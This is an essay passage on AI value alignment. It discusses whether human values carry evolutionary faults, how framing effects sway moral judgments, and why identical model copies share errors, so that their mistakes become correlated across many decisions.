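Human values may also have stable faults. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. If evolution left us caring too little about strangers, for example, we might care too little however a case was worded, and a model that copied our values faithfully would have the same fault.

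Framing effects are the best experimental evidence for the pessimistic view, since they show that a few words can lead people to contradictory choices about the same programs. Better models of vision led to perturbations that swayed people far more, and a systematic search using a good enough model of people's moral judgment might similarly find much more manipulative wordings.

Changing someone's mind about a hard dilemma, however, is very different from making them approve of something monstrous. The moral experiments mostly used difficult cases, and many supposed influences, such as bad smells, had very little effect. People can also check a first reaction by reasoning or by asking others. Brief reflection didn't protect the philosophers and other academics Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, but months of discussion with people who had heard the question worded differently might.

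### One error across many decisions

Copying a model also copies its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide one appeal, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. They will wrongly reject about 50 appeals, and almost certainly fewer than 80. If 1,000 copies of a model decide the appeals instead, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that makes every copy wrongly reject its appeal, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

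Copies are also less useful as second opinions. If eleven people each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong about 1.2% of the time. If eleven copies of a model each have the same 20% chance but always make the same mistakes, their majority will be wrong 20% of the time.

Real people and models fall between these extremes. People's errors are not independent, since the wording of the disease problem pushes most of the people it affects in the same direction. Copies of a model don't always agree, because a model can change its verdict when it answers the same question again. A majority vote among repeated runs can remove this random variation, but not a bias that affects every run.

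Combining different models should help more, because each has some faults that the others don't. But an adversarial image made to fool one network often fools others, and language models that learn from similar text may share mistakes.

One advantage of a shared fault is that developers can correct it in every copy at once, whereas retraining 1,000 officials would be slow and uneven. But developers have to find the fault first, and a test of 1,000 random cases has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 10,000. If the model then makes ten million decisions, it will get about 1,000 of them wrong, even if nobody is trying to exploit the fault.
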